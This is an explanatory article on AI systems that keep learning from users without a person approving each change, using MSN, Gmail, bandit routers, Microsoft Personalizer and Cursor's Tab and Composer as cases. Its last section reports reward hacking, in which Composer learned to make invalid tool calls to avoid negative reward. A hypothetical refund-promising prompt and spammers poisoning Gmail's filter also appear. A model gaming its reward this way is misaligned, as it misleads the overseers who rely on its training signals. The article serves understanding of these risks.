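# AI systems that learn from deployment without a developer approving each change

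## When does a system learn from its users without a developer deciding?

Some AI systems keep changing after their developers release them. An email filter adjusts to the messages people report as spam, and a news site rearranges its front page based on what readers click. Engineers call this a feedback loop, meaning that the system's behaviour produces data that changes its later behaviour. Such loops are much older than chatbots, and they are useful wherever conditions change faster than a team can rewrite its software. Developers now also use them in coding assistants and in agents, which are AI models set up to carry out tasks with tools.

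Somebody wrote the learning loop, chose its objective and can usually switch it off. But in some loops nobody checks individual changes before they reach users, so it is hard to say how much of the resulting behaviour the developer chose. The answer depends on which decisions people made themselves and which they left to an automatic rule.

### Some vocabulary

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights. In a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, each weight controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains this process for general readers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers can test it, release it, or go back to it if a newer one turns out badly.

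A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives the toy example of a news site that shows politics articles to adults and sports articles to teenagers. In practice the policy is often a model, so changing its weights changes the policy.

The reward is a numerical score for an action, which training is meant to increase. On a news site, it might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. For software that decides how long to wait before rebooting an unresponsive machine, Agarwal's team used the negative of the machine's total downtime, so less downtime meant a higher score. Training on rewards, called reinforcement learning (RL), changes the weights so that actions with high scores become more likely in similar situations.

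### Once around the loop

Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft built the Decision Service, which ordered the news stories on the MSN homepage. It is a decade old and fairly simple, so the steps are easy to see.

When a reader opened the page, the software first picked an article for the most prominent slot, using the reader's location and, for logged-in readers, their age and the topics they had clicked on before. About a third of the time it picked at random instead, which was necessary because a click on one article gives no information about articles the reader never saw. A system that shows only the articles it currently rates highest collects data that favour those articles.

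For each choice, the software then logged the information it had about the reader, which article it picked and how likely it had been to pick it. This step is easy to get wrong. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story into a slot, overriding the software. A typical system would log the editors' story as if the software had chosen it, and a model trained on that log would learn from false data.

The system then has to turn its log into a training signal. Clicks arrive after varying delays, and clickbait gets its clicks quickly, so a system that counted clicks as they came in would temporarily favor clickbait. To avoid this, the Decision Service waited ten minutes after every choice before scoring it and releasing it for training.

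A learning program uses the signal to change the system. At MSN, it adjusted the weights of the model that ranked the articles. A person or a program should then test the new version. The Decision Service could estimate from its logs how well a policy would have done without running it, and its designers pointed out that software could use those estimates to roll back a bad policy automatically. Finally, the new version reaches users, whose clicks provide the signal for the next update. MSN's servers received a new model every five minutes, or 288 a day, which is far more than any team could inspect.

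The same steps, in nearly the same order, appear in much larger systems. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor deploys a checkpoint, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from programmers' interactions with it, and turns the programmers' responses into rewards, although inferring satisfaction from their behaviour is much less precise than counting clicks. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

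### Four decisions

"Did a person decide?" is too blunt a question to put to a loop like MSN's, because there are at least four things to decide:

- the success criterion: what counts as a good result
- the limits: which data the loop may use, and which kinds of change it may make
- the release: whether a given change goes to users
- the stop: when to halt the loop or undo what it has done

A person can make any of these, or write a rule that makes it.

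At MSN, people chose clicks as the success criterion. Another customer of the same service, TrackRevenue, chose to maximise advertising revenue instead. Maximising clicks is risky because readers may click on things they later regret. Agarwal's team checked for this and found that longer-term measures, such as how often each reader came back, held steady or improved while clicks rose. They took this as evidence that clicks lined up with longer-term goals "in this case", and it supports little beyond that.

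Editors also set limits on the software by selecting the few dozen articles it could choose from, and they could lock a slot whenever they liked. However often the model changed, it could only show stories that an editor had picked. This greatly restricted the feedback loop without slowing it down.

Practice varies most at the release step. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers who run machine-learning systems, sorts teams by how much they have automated. At the lowest level, people carry out every step by hand and release a new model perhaps a couple of times a year. One level up, a pipeline retrains the model automatically on a schedule, when new data arrive, or when performance drops. The pipeline compares the new model's scores with the current one's, checks that the new model works consistently across segments of the data, and puts it into service, usually for a small share of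 users first. The team approves and deploys the pipeline once, rather than each model it produces.

The pipeline that Google Cloud describes also stops automatically if incoming data have an unexpected format, so that the team can investigate. It keeps a pointer to the previous model in case someone needs to restore it.

A loop runs without human judgment when no person decides whether to release each change. People can still make all three of the other decisions, as they largely did at MSN, where they chose the goal and the articles and could step in.

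An engineer who writes the rule "release the new model if it scores better" approves a test without seeing which models will pass it. Two models can get the same score but treat a particular reader quite differently, without anyone having chosen between them. The engineer has still partly made the release decisions in advance by writing the rule, which is why the developer stays responsible for a good deal.

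The definition is hard to apply in some cases. A person who clicks "approve" on hundreds of versions a day without reading anything satisfies the definition's wording but not its intent. Published accounts are also often vague about whether a person approves each change. Jackson and colleagues write of Composer, "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint." That "we" could be an engineer looking at a page of test results or a script that an engineer wrote months earlier, which are different kinds of loop under the definition.

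Some systems learn a great deal from users but still fall outside this category because people judge the result before release. For example, a company may collect a year of ratings from a chatbot's users, train a new version on them, evaluate it and then have staff decide whether to release it.

### What can change

Loops differ in which part of the system they change. The parts below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to read and reverse.

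The mildest change a system can make is to how it splits traffic between fixed options. Suppose a shop's staff have written two versions of its checkout page. The system can automatically send more visitors to whichever version sells more. Customers still see only pages that a person wrote, and staff can undo the change by resetting one percentage.

An assistant can store notes about a user or earlier tasks in a separate database and look them up later, so a chatbot can appear to remember someone while its weights stay unchanged. No developer approves each note, so memory can create a feedback loop without human judgment, though it usually affects only one person. An agent may also revise its instructions, the text it reads before starting work. The notes and instructions are both written in ordinary language, so a person can read a change and delete it.

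An agent's scaffold is the software around its model, including the memory and instructions just mentioned and the code and tools that let the model act in the world. A loop that rewrites the code can change when the agent plans, which programs it can run and how it checks its work. People can read code, but it takes longer than reading memory or instructions, and a small edit can have effects far from where it was made.

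The last kind of change is to the model's weights. MSN's loop also changed weights, but its model was small, and people had chosen the articles it could pick from. In a large language model, the weights affect everything the model does. If an assistant retrieves a harmful document, its developer can delete the document, but there is no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from the weights (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026). The remaining option is to restore an older checkpoint, which erases everything the model has learned since, including anything useful.

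The weights of most leading chatbots stay fixed between releases, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, partly because learning from live conversations could overwrite the model's existing abilities and safety training. A thumbs-up during a chat therefore doesn't change the weights at the time, as Transformer notes, even if the company later uses it in training.

Commercial interest in the other parts is growing. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them*, a 2026 newsletter issue, counts more than 20 startups built around some version of a learning loop. Its author expects changes to memory and instructions to spread first, because they are cheap and reversible, and describes these systems as "keeping a person at the approval step". If that holds, many products that advertise learning from use will still rely on human judgment. But the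 approval step is the slow and expensive part, so I would not count on every company keeping it.

### A spam filter, decision by decision

Gmail's spam filter is the example most people have used. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), written from inside Google, describes an early version. The system counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain, based partly on automatic classification and partly on people clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It used these counts to compute a reputation score for each source, and sent mail from sources with very low scores straight to the spam label. Google also trained classification rules on the reports. The filters still "learn from user actions", according to Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022).

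Google decided what counted as success when it defined spam as anything the user does not want. The filter would have learned something else if Google had defined spam as "unsolicited advertising". Google's definition lets users decide much of what counts as spam, and they disagree. Some people want a shop's weekly bulletin and others report it. The definition also treats a tedious advert and a message that steals bank details alike. Taylor and colleagues suggested penalising mistakes about the second more heavily, but a person would still have to decide how much more.

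The hard part is deciding which data to use. People report only the filter's mistakes, and many never report anything. Suppose a new scam reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If engineers treat silence as approval, the training data will contain 700 copies of the scam marked as good mail, and the next filter may be worse than the last. Google's engineers wrote rules for sampling messages to reduce this problem.

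Some user reports are also deliberately false. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, though this also reduces the influence of honest users who report diligently. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* described a separate language model that reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

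Bursztein recommends running the new filter beside the old one on the same mail and comparing their outputs before launch. He also recommends a regression test, in which every new filter must correctly classify a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages. An engineer can review the results before launching the filter, or a script can launch any filter that passes, in which case no person has judged the change. For sender reputations, waiting for a person to approve each new score would defeat the purpose, because reputations can change very quickly and a phishing campaign can change its source and content by the hour.

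Bursztein advises teams to have controls ready that delay or halt processing while engineers debug a filter, and to know in advance whom to call. Restoring yesterday's filter is easy if someone saved it, but the messages it would have let through are already in spam folders, which many users hardly ever check, as Google's engineers had already noticed in 2007.

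## How do bandit experiments pick winners without a person choosing?

Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test. Spotify's *Experimentation Glossary* defines this as a randomized experiment that splits users into two groups, with one group seeing the current version and the other a changed version. Suppose a company has two prompts, or sets of developer-written instructions, for the language model in its customer-service assistant. The assistant uses prompt A with 100 customers and prompt B with another 100. Sixty people in the first group press thumbs-up, and 50 in the second.

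Someone then has to decide what to do. If the prompts were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 15% of the time, so the result misses the conventional 5% threshold. A product manager might extend the test, choose A anyway because its answers are shorter and cheaper, or reject A because of complaints that the thumb ratings didn't capture. OpenAI runs A/B tests on new versions of ChatGPT, and its staff weigh the results against other evidence before a release.

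A bandit algorithm replaces the product manager's decision with a formula. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them has to find out which pays best while paying to play. People choose the options, the reward and the formula beforehand. The software then sends more users to the options that earn more reward, without anyone having to read the results.

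### Thompson sampling

A common method is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The algorithm starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every approval rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any customer has seen a prompt. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down then shifts the estimate. After 60 approvals in 100 trials, prompt A's true approval rate probably lies between 50% and 69%. Prompt B's probably lies between 40% and 60%. The ranges overlap, so B could still be the better prompt.

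The curve that describes each estimate is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Thompson Sampling Selection*, the documentation of a program that chooses between language models, a success adds one to the first parameter and a failure adds one to the second. Under a uniform prior both start at 1, so A now has Beta(61, 41) and B has Beta(51, 51).

When the next customer arrives, the software draws one random approval rate from each prompt's distribution and uses the prompt with the higher draw. If it draws 57% for A and 52% for B, the customer gets A. B has the higher draw about 8% of the time, so about 8% of the next customers see B. That is also the probability, given the data so far, that B is the better prompt.

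That share changes as results come in. If eight of B's next ten customers approve and A's record stays the same, B's share rises to about one in seven. If only two approve, it falls to about 3%. If the original approval rates had held over 1,000 trials of each prompt, B's share would be a few in a million. B would in effect have been dropped, without a person deciding to drop it or the software declaring a winner.

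On the same 200 results, the A/B test was inconclusive, while the bandit already favours A by more than eleven to one. The bandit can act on weak evidence because B still gets some traffic, so a run of good results for B can raise its share again.

### Different winners for different users

Suppose half the customers in each group had technical problems and the other half had questions about their bills. Prompt A satisfied 45 of its 50 technical customers but only 15 of its 50 billing customers. Prompt B satisfied 20 technical customers and 30 billing customers. The totals are still 60 and 50, so Thompson sampling would send nearly all the billing customers to prompt A, even though it satisfied half as many of them as prompt B.

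A contextual bandit uses information about the user or the request to make each choice. Agarwal and Langford report that clicks on MSN rose 26% when Microsoft deployed a contextual bandit to rank the site's news in January 2016.

With only two kinds of customer, the software could keep a separate tally for each. Real requests differ in far too many ways for that, so a contextual bandit learns to predict the reward instead. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution*, designed one that picks a language model for each message in a conversation and learns from whether the user is satisfied. It turns the message into a list of numbers, x. For each language model it keeps a list of learned weights, θ, and gives the model this score:

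score = x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Each language model's score is its predicted chance of satisfying the user plus a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A records which messages the model has already handled, so the bonus is large when the model has handled few similar messages. The designers choose α, which sets how much the bonus counts. The model with the highest score answers. If the user is unhappy, the software adds the failed answer to the context and chooses again.

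Poon and colleagues proved a limit on how much users lose this way. They measure the loss as regret, the total reward missed by not always making the best choice. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of conversations, so the average loss per conversation shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that satisfaction depends linearly on the features, an assumption they adopt "for analytical simplicity". It also treats each choice separately, so it doesn't cover whether a different sequence of models would have served the user better.

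A contextual bandit is harder for a person to check than an ordinary one. An ordinary bandit assigns each option a single percentage of traffic, which a manager can read at a glance. A contextual bandit's split depends on thousands of combinations of features, so the team may never learn that some small group of users always gets the cheaper model.

### Earning during the test or finding the best

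Thompson sampling is designed to keep regret low while it learns. If A's true approval rate is 60% and B's is 50%, splitting 10,000 customers evenly produces about 500 fewer approvals than assigning everyone to A. A bandit that soon moves most people to A loses far fewer.

Many teams want to finish the experiment, keep one option and delete the rest. This requires identifying the best option with confidence, and Thompson sampling is slow at that. Once one option pulls ahead, the others get so little traffic that evidence about them builds up slowly. If two options are close, it can take a very long time to establish which is better. TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* cites research showing that no algorithm can be optimal both for getting good results during the experiment and for identifying the best option, so someone has to choose between these aims.

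TensorZero was a startup that made an open-source gateway, a program that sits between an application and the language models it calls. The gateway used a method called Track-and-Stop to identify the best option. The company's description of it is product documentation, which is better evidence of how the software worked than of how much it helped. TensorZero has since closed. Its chief executive, Gabriel Bianconi, wrote that the company was winding the project down, in a discussion started in June by hek2sch (2026), *AI OSS tool repo goes archived over night after raising $7.3M Seed*. The code remains available, but the team no longer maintains it.

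### Track-and-Stop, step by step

A developer gave the gateway a task, a metric and a list of variants. A variant might be a particular model with a particular prompt. The gateway first tried the variants in rotation until each had about ten results. After that, it recalculated every few minutes which traffic split would identify the best variant with the fewest requests.

The best split of traffic is rarely even. A clearly bad variant needs little further testing, so most of the traffic goes to the close contenders. A variant with erratic results also needs more trials than a steady one. The gateway assigned each request at random according to the current split, which let it process many requests at once and handle ratings that arrived hours or days later.

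TensorZero also checked repeatedly whether the experiment could stop, using a generalized likelihood ratio test, which allows for repeated checking. An ordinary significance test doesn't, because its error rate holds only if the team fixes the length of the experiment in advance. A team that checks every morning and stops at the first p-value below 5% will declare false winners far more than 5% of the time.

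The test compares two explanations of the data, one in which the leading variant is the best and one in which some rival is at least as good. The software finds the version of each explanation that best fits the results, then calculates how much more likely the results are under the first than under the second. In the customer-service example, the best-fitting version of the second explanation is that both prompts have a true approval rate of 55%. The results are less than three times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, and that ratio is much too small to stop the experiment. The ratio has to pass a threshold that depends on how many results have come in and how much risk of error the developer accepts.

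The developer limits the risk of declaring the wrong winner with a number called delta. At the default of 0.05, that risk is at most 5%, however often the software checks the results. A smaller delta means a longer experiment, and a delta of zero would require infinitely many samples.

A second number, epsilon, sets how far from the best a winning variant can be. At its default of zero, the test looks for the single best variant. If a developer sets it to 0.02 for a metric based on approval rates, the test may accept any variant within two percentage points of the best. This can greatly reduce the traffic needed when two variants are nearly equal and the choice between them hardly matters.

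When the test passed its threshold, the gateway sent all later traffic to the winning variant. A developer could watch the experiment on a dashboard and add variants while it ran, but the switch didn't require anyone's approval.

TensorZero demonstrated the method by extracting the names of people, places and organisations from text. It tested four variants, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each with a simple and a detailed prompt. An answer counted as a success only if it exactly matched the correct list of names. The company used the default delta and epsilon and capped the experiment at 2,000 requests.

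About halfway through, Sonnet with the detailed prompt was getting 39.7% of the traffic and Sonnet with the simple prompt 38.4%. The two Haiku variants shared the remaining 22% or so. Somewhere between the 959th and the 1,255th request, the software picked Sonnet with the detailed prompt and sent it every later request. This case was easy in one respect, because the correct answers were known. Most products have to rely on a vaguer signal, such as a rating or a sale.

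TensorZero said its method cut the average time to find the best variant by 37% compared with "simple A/B testing" in the company's own simulations. Both methods used the same stopping test and differed only in how they split traffic, so the figure doesn't measure how much time a team would save by switching from its usual way of running experiments.

Delta limits only the chance of picking the wrong variant on the chosen metric, and a variant with a better average can still harm some users. The guarantee also applies only to the period of the experiment. Once all the traffic goes to one variant, the gateway collects no more data on the others. If customers' needs change a month later and the rejected prompt would now do better, the software cannot detect this until someone starts a new experiment.

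### Where people could step in at Personalizer

Microsoft's Personalizer, a cloud service that chose what to show each user, had more review points. An application sent it a list of options, such as articles or products, with facts about the user and the options. Personalizer returned one option, and the application later reported a reward between 0 and 1 for that choice.

A new Personalizer had learned nothing and would have chosen badly, so Microsoft provided an apprentice mode, in which the application kept making its own choices while Personalizer learned to predict them. Users saw no difference. Microsoft advised customers to switch to online mode, in which users received Personalizer's choices, once Personalizer matched the application's choices 60–80% of the time. Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* gave the threshold as 75–85%. A person had to select online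 mode on the settings page and save the change.

A high match percentage showed the person deciding whether to switch that Personalizer could imitate the old rule, but not that it would do any better. Microsoft warned customers that apprentice mode was unsuitable for measuring improvement. Evidence of improvement could only come from users after the switch.

In online mode, Personalizer trained constantly on the rewards it received, without anyone approving each update. Customers could check on it with an offline evaluation, which used logs, as MSN's system could, to estimate how well other training settings would have performed. If the evaluation found better settings, the customer could apply them at once or save them and decide later, according to Microsoft's *Learning policy and settings*. Microsoft also recommended A/B tests for effects that the reward didn't measure. For example, a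 new shop layout might get people to check out sooner but spend less per order.

Microsoft then also automated the choice of settings that control how the model learns, including how much each new example changes it. A feature called Auto-Optimize periodically ran an offline evaluation, searched for better settings and applied them. It was on by default for new Personalizer loops, although Microsoft told customers in its documentation not to change these settings unless they understood the effects.

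Auto-Optimize, a feature of Microsoft's Personalizer, normally used the last two weeks of data and went further back if there was too little. It changed the settings only if the new ones had a higher estimated average reward than the current ones and a higher lower bound on the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In Microsoft's example, the application's original rule earned an average reward of 0.20 and Personalizer's current settings earned 0.30. If Auto-Optimize found settings with an estimated reward of 0.40 that also met the confidence interval condition, it switched to them.

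The second condition is weaker than it sounds. If the current settings score 0.30 (interval 0.27 to 0.33) and the new ones score 0.31 (interval 0.28 to 0.34), the new settings pass both conditions even though the intervals almost coincide. The improvement could easily be due to chance. Microsoft also acknowledged that the evaluation used past data and that the future might differ.

Customers could turn Auto-Optimize off and review its last 24 runs, including each run's estimated rewards and whether it had changed anything. But it overwrote the old settings, so Microsoft told customers who needed an audit trail or a backup to download copies themselves. People still chose the reward and the options, while Auto-Optimize adjusted how the system learned from them.

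Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023. Its *Ending Support in 2026* lists the service's retirement date as 1 October 2026. The company recommended that customers move to its open-source learning-loop software.

### Choosing between language models

Companies now also use bandits to choose among language models. Dozens are available, differing in price, speed and ability, and a program called a router decides which one handles each request.

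ZenML's *Cost-Efficient LLM Routing with Online Learning and Thompson Sampling* describes a router that Ramp, a financial technology company, built for its own products. Each team at Ramp lists the models it is willing to use, in order of preference. For each model, the router estimates the chance that the provider will fail to answer or that the answer will miss its deadline. It tracks failures with a running average that gives recent ones more weight. To estimate the chance of a late answer, it uses Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible distribution of response times for each model and calculating how often the model would miss the deadline. It then weighs the risk against the price.

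Ramp first tried this on a feature that had to sort results within six seconds. During the trial, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite began rejecting requests because of usage limits. The router moved traffic to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Nano and moved it back when Gemini recovered. It also picked OpenAI's half-price "flex" service over the standard one. That choice is often risky because flex can be slow, but the two had similar median response times in this period (1.73 and 1.84 seconds). On both, though, at least one request in 20 took longer than six seconds.

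ZenML reports that in a broader experiment Ramp saved more than 25% and its error rate fell by 0.09 percentage points, but notes that the drop in errors could be chance and that it is unclear what the savings were measured against. Ramp now sells its router to other companies. It says the router handles more than 2.75 trillion tokens a month and has cut Ramp's own AI costs by roughly 30%.

The bandit in ZenML's account learns about response times but not answer quality, which the teams control through their lists. If a model starts flattering users or giving bad advice, that won't change how much traffic the bandit sends it.

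LiteLLM, another gateway, went further and let users' reactions affect the choice. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Adaptive Router* sorts requests into seven types, such as writing, factual questions and code generation, and tracks how well each model does on each type. In its example, a user asks for a script, requests a change and then writes "perfect, that worked. thanks!" The router counts this as a sign of satisfaction and becomes more likely to pick the same model for similar requests.

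The router's operator sets the weights for quality and cost, which default to 0.7 and 0.3. For roughly the first ten requests per model, the router relies on quality ratings supplied by the operator, and after that it relies on users' reactions. The operator can look up the current estimates at any time.

The router detects satisfaction crudely, by matching patterns in the text, and LiteLLM says that the patterns favour English. If a product has customers in several countries, the router could therefore end up choosing models for all of them based mainly on the reactions of English speakers. Thanks are also an unreliable sign of a good answer, because some people say thank you for answers they haven't checked.

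The next version of LiteLLM's router gave the bandit less control. In *Auto Router v2* (Dholakia, 2026), the company's chief executive describes a router that first sorts requests by difficulty. People decide which models may handle each level, and an optional bandit chooses only among those models. Users had asked for routing that was easier to debug, so that a team could find out, for instance, why a response cost four times as much as usual. The new router logs which rule routed each request and where it went.

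### When a model writes the options

All these bandits choose from a list. Thompson sampling can divide traffic between two prompts, but it can't write a third, and if both are poor it will settle on the better one. This limits how much the software can improve a product, but it also keeps these experiments fairly safe, much as the editors' choice of articles did at MSN.

TensorZero wanted to remove that limit by generating new options automatically, which it called "the next frontier." It built a tool called Autopilot, which was in private beta before the company closed. TensorZero said Autopilot could use feedback to write and refine prompts, then run A/B tests to find the winners. In *We're building an automated AI engineer, and it works*, Mehta and Bianconi reported improvements on every benchmark they had tried, though they were describing their own product.

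Suppose a model writes hundreds of prompts for a company's customer-service assistant, and a bandit tests them using customers' thumbs-up ratings. If one prompt told the assistant to promise everybody a refund, it would probably win. No employee would have proposed that prompt, but the bandit's formula wouldn't remove it, because customers prefer it. The more prompts the model writes, the more likely it is that one will earn high ratings in a way the company would never have accepted.

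Errors also add up. A 5% risk of picking the wrong winner is tolerable in a single experiment, but a system that runs 100 in a row could get about five wrong, and each mistake might become the starting point for the next round of prompts.

A company could keep a person involved by having someone read each new prompt before the test begins. Prompts are short, so this takes minutes, and the bandit can still do all the measuring. In TensorZero's plans for such tools, engineers would still decide how to measure success and which behaviours to encourage, and would leave "the low-level implementation details" to an automated system. A prompt's wording can set company policy, for example by including an instruction to promise refunds, so someone should read it before it is used with customers, even though it may look like one of those details.

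## How does a coding assistant retrain on its users several times a day?

A bandit chooses from existing options, so somebody can read them all before the experiment starts. Nobody can do that with a model that writes code, because it generates each suggestion from its weights. If a company retrains those weights on users' reactions, anything the model writes may change. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has retrained two models this way. Tab suggests small edits while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and edits the code.

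### When Tab should suggest nothing

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trained Tab on its users in 2025. The model ran every time a programmer typed a character or moved the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. If a suggestion appeared, the programmer could press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could guess what the programmer would do next, so Tab had to learn when to show nothing.

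A simpler solution is to filter out weak suggestions with a second, smaller model, as GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, did in 2022. Parth Thakkar found that Copilot's filter scored suggestions using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. An engineer can read that cutoff and change it in a minute. Cursor wanted to use what Tab had already learned about code, so it trained Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions, which means the cutoff is somewhere in Tab's weights and nobody can look it up.

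People still choose the cutoff, but they do it through the rewards. In the example that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15, so Tab does better by showing it. At 10%, the expected reward is 0.075 − 0.225 = −0.15, and showing nothing is better. The two choices are equal at 25%.

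The rewards reflect how annoying the team thinks a wrong suggestion is. With these numbers, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. A team that found wrong suggestions more annoying could use 0.60 and −0.40, which would raise the cutoff to 40%. Cursor's real reward was more complicated, because it also accounted for a suggestion's size and Tab's ability to jump to another part of the code and suggest more edits there.

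Jackson and colleagues don't give the model the probability that a programmer will accept a suggestion. They presume that it learns some internal estimate of this, "but we leave that up to the optimizer." Training determined which of the millions of possible suggestions met the target they chose.

### The policy gradient

Cursor turns these rewards into new weights with a policy gradient method. It relies on this formula:

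∇J(θ) = E[R(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)]

Here s is the situation, which for Tab is the state of the programmer's code, and a is the model's action. The model's weights are θ, and π(a|s) is the probability that a model with those weights takes action a in situation s. R(s,a) is the reward, and J(θ) is the model's average reward. ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the actions the model itself takes.

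For each suggestion, the software calculates what small change to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely. It multiplies the change by the reward, so a negative reward reverses its direction. It then averages the results over many suggestions and adjusts the weights slightly.

Suppose Tab makes the same suggestion in ten similar situations, and one programmer accepts it. The acceptance pushes the suggestion's probability up with a strength of 0.75. The nine rejections each push it down with a strength of 0.25, or 2.25 in total, so the suggestion becomes rarer. If four programmers had accepted, the upward pushes would have totaled 3 and the downward ones 1.5, and the suggestion would have become more common. A suggestion becomes more common when programmers accept it more than 25% of the time, and rarer when they accept it less often than that.

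This only works if the model varies its behaviour, because training can't reinforce a suggestion the model never makes. MSN's software picked articles at random for the same reason. With Tab, a bad experiment does little harm, since a programmer can ignore a suggestion in a second.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same. If the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 300, the new one would have shown 790 and they would have accepted about 303. Rejected suggestions would have fallen from 700 to 487. Tab therefore gave programmers about as much help as before while interrupting them much less, which is what it was rewarded for in training.

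### Why the data have to be fresh

The formula averages over actions taken by the model being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the old logs contain a different model's actions. Engineers call data on-policy when they come from the same version that is being trained. The only way to get on-policy data from real users is to give them the new version and record their interactions with it.

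Suppose Tab often proposes whole functions, programmers reject most of them, and an update makes such proposals rare. The old log still contains thousands of those rejections and very little about the shorter suggestions that have replaced them. Another update from the same log would make whole-function proposals rarer still, and could leave Tab unable to propose a function even when the programmer wants one. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid stale data in their account of Composer.

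Cursor therefore built its systems for speed. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. At 400 million requests a day, each update could draw on 25 to 33 million requests.

Human review would slow learning, but it wouldn't spoil the data as long as training waited for the review to finish. If each review of Composer took eight hours, its five-hour cycle would take 13 hours, and Cursor would release fewer than two versions a day instead of nearly five. During the review, users would keep producing data with the old version, and those data would be stale for the new one. Cursor would have to leave expensive computers idle or train on the stale data anyway.

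Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the graphics processors used for training on live users already spend a long time idle. Training in simulation avoids much of this waiting by letting the data lag a few updates behind the model.

Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between versions but would eventually have to lengthen it, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users can't judge the result until a task ends. Longer intervals would leave more time for review, if Cursor chose to use it that way.

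### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer learns most of its skills in simulated coding sessions before any users work with it. Simulations can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes plans and gets annoyed. Cursor added training on live users, which it calls real-time RL, so that Composer could learn from those reactions directly.

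The editor on the programmer's machine records how the programmer reacts to Composer's responses, such as by keeping an edit or sending an unhappy follow-up message. Cursor's servers turn these reactions into rewards, which the training program uses to update Composer's weights.

Live training gives a much weaker signal per task than simulation. In simulation, Composer can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. A real programmer asks once and gets one answer. If the programmer is unhappy, the cause might be the answer, the request or an unrelated bug. Cursor needs very large batches of data for the effects of requests and unrelated bugs to average out.

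The new version must then pass a set of evaluations that includes CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. A typical CursorBench task gives the model a short, vague request and requires changes to 181 lines of code, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor also has narrower tests, such as whether the model avoids editing when the user has only asked a question. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the version to users and the cycle begins again. Smaller regressions can still get through each time and add up over many releases.

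In 2026, Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally got into the model's training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor couldn't tell how large it was. Grok 4.5 is a different model from Composer, but the accident shows how a score can rise without the model getting better at new work.

Cursor also measured the effect on users. It ran A/B tests behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user, and reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

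| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and the company did not publish the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training is meant to increase, so they are good evidence that the training raised its target signals but weaker evidence that the code improved.

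### Broken tool calls

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer, each of which started with an engineer's decision that looked reasonable.

Composer works by calling tools, for instance to open a file or run a command. Some calls are invalid, perhaps because they name a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls before training. Composer then learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

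Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. Real attempts earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. A broken call earns nothing, because the example never reaches the training program. The probabilities of all the things Composer might do have to add up to 100%, so some of the probability that real attempts lose goes to broken calls, even though they earn no reward.

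Programmers presumably noticed that Composer was failing, but their reactions were discarded with the rest of the example. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem. They fixed it by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt, which averages −0.6, is again the better choice.

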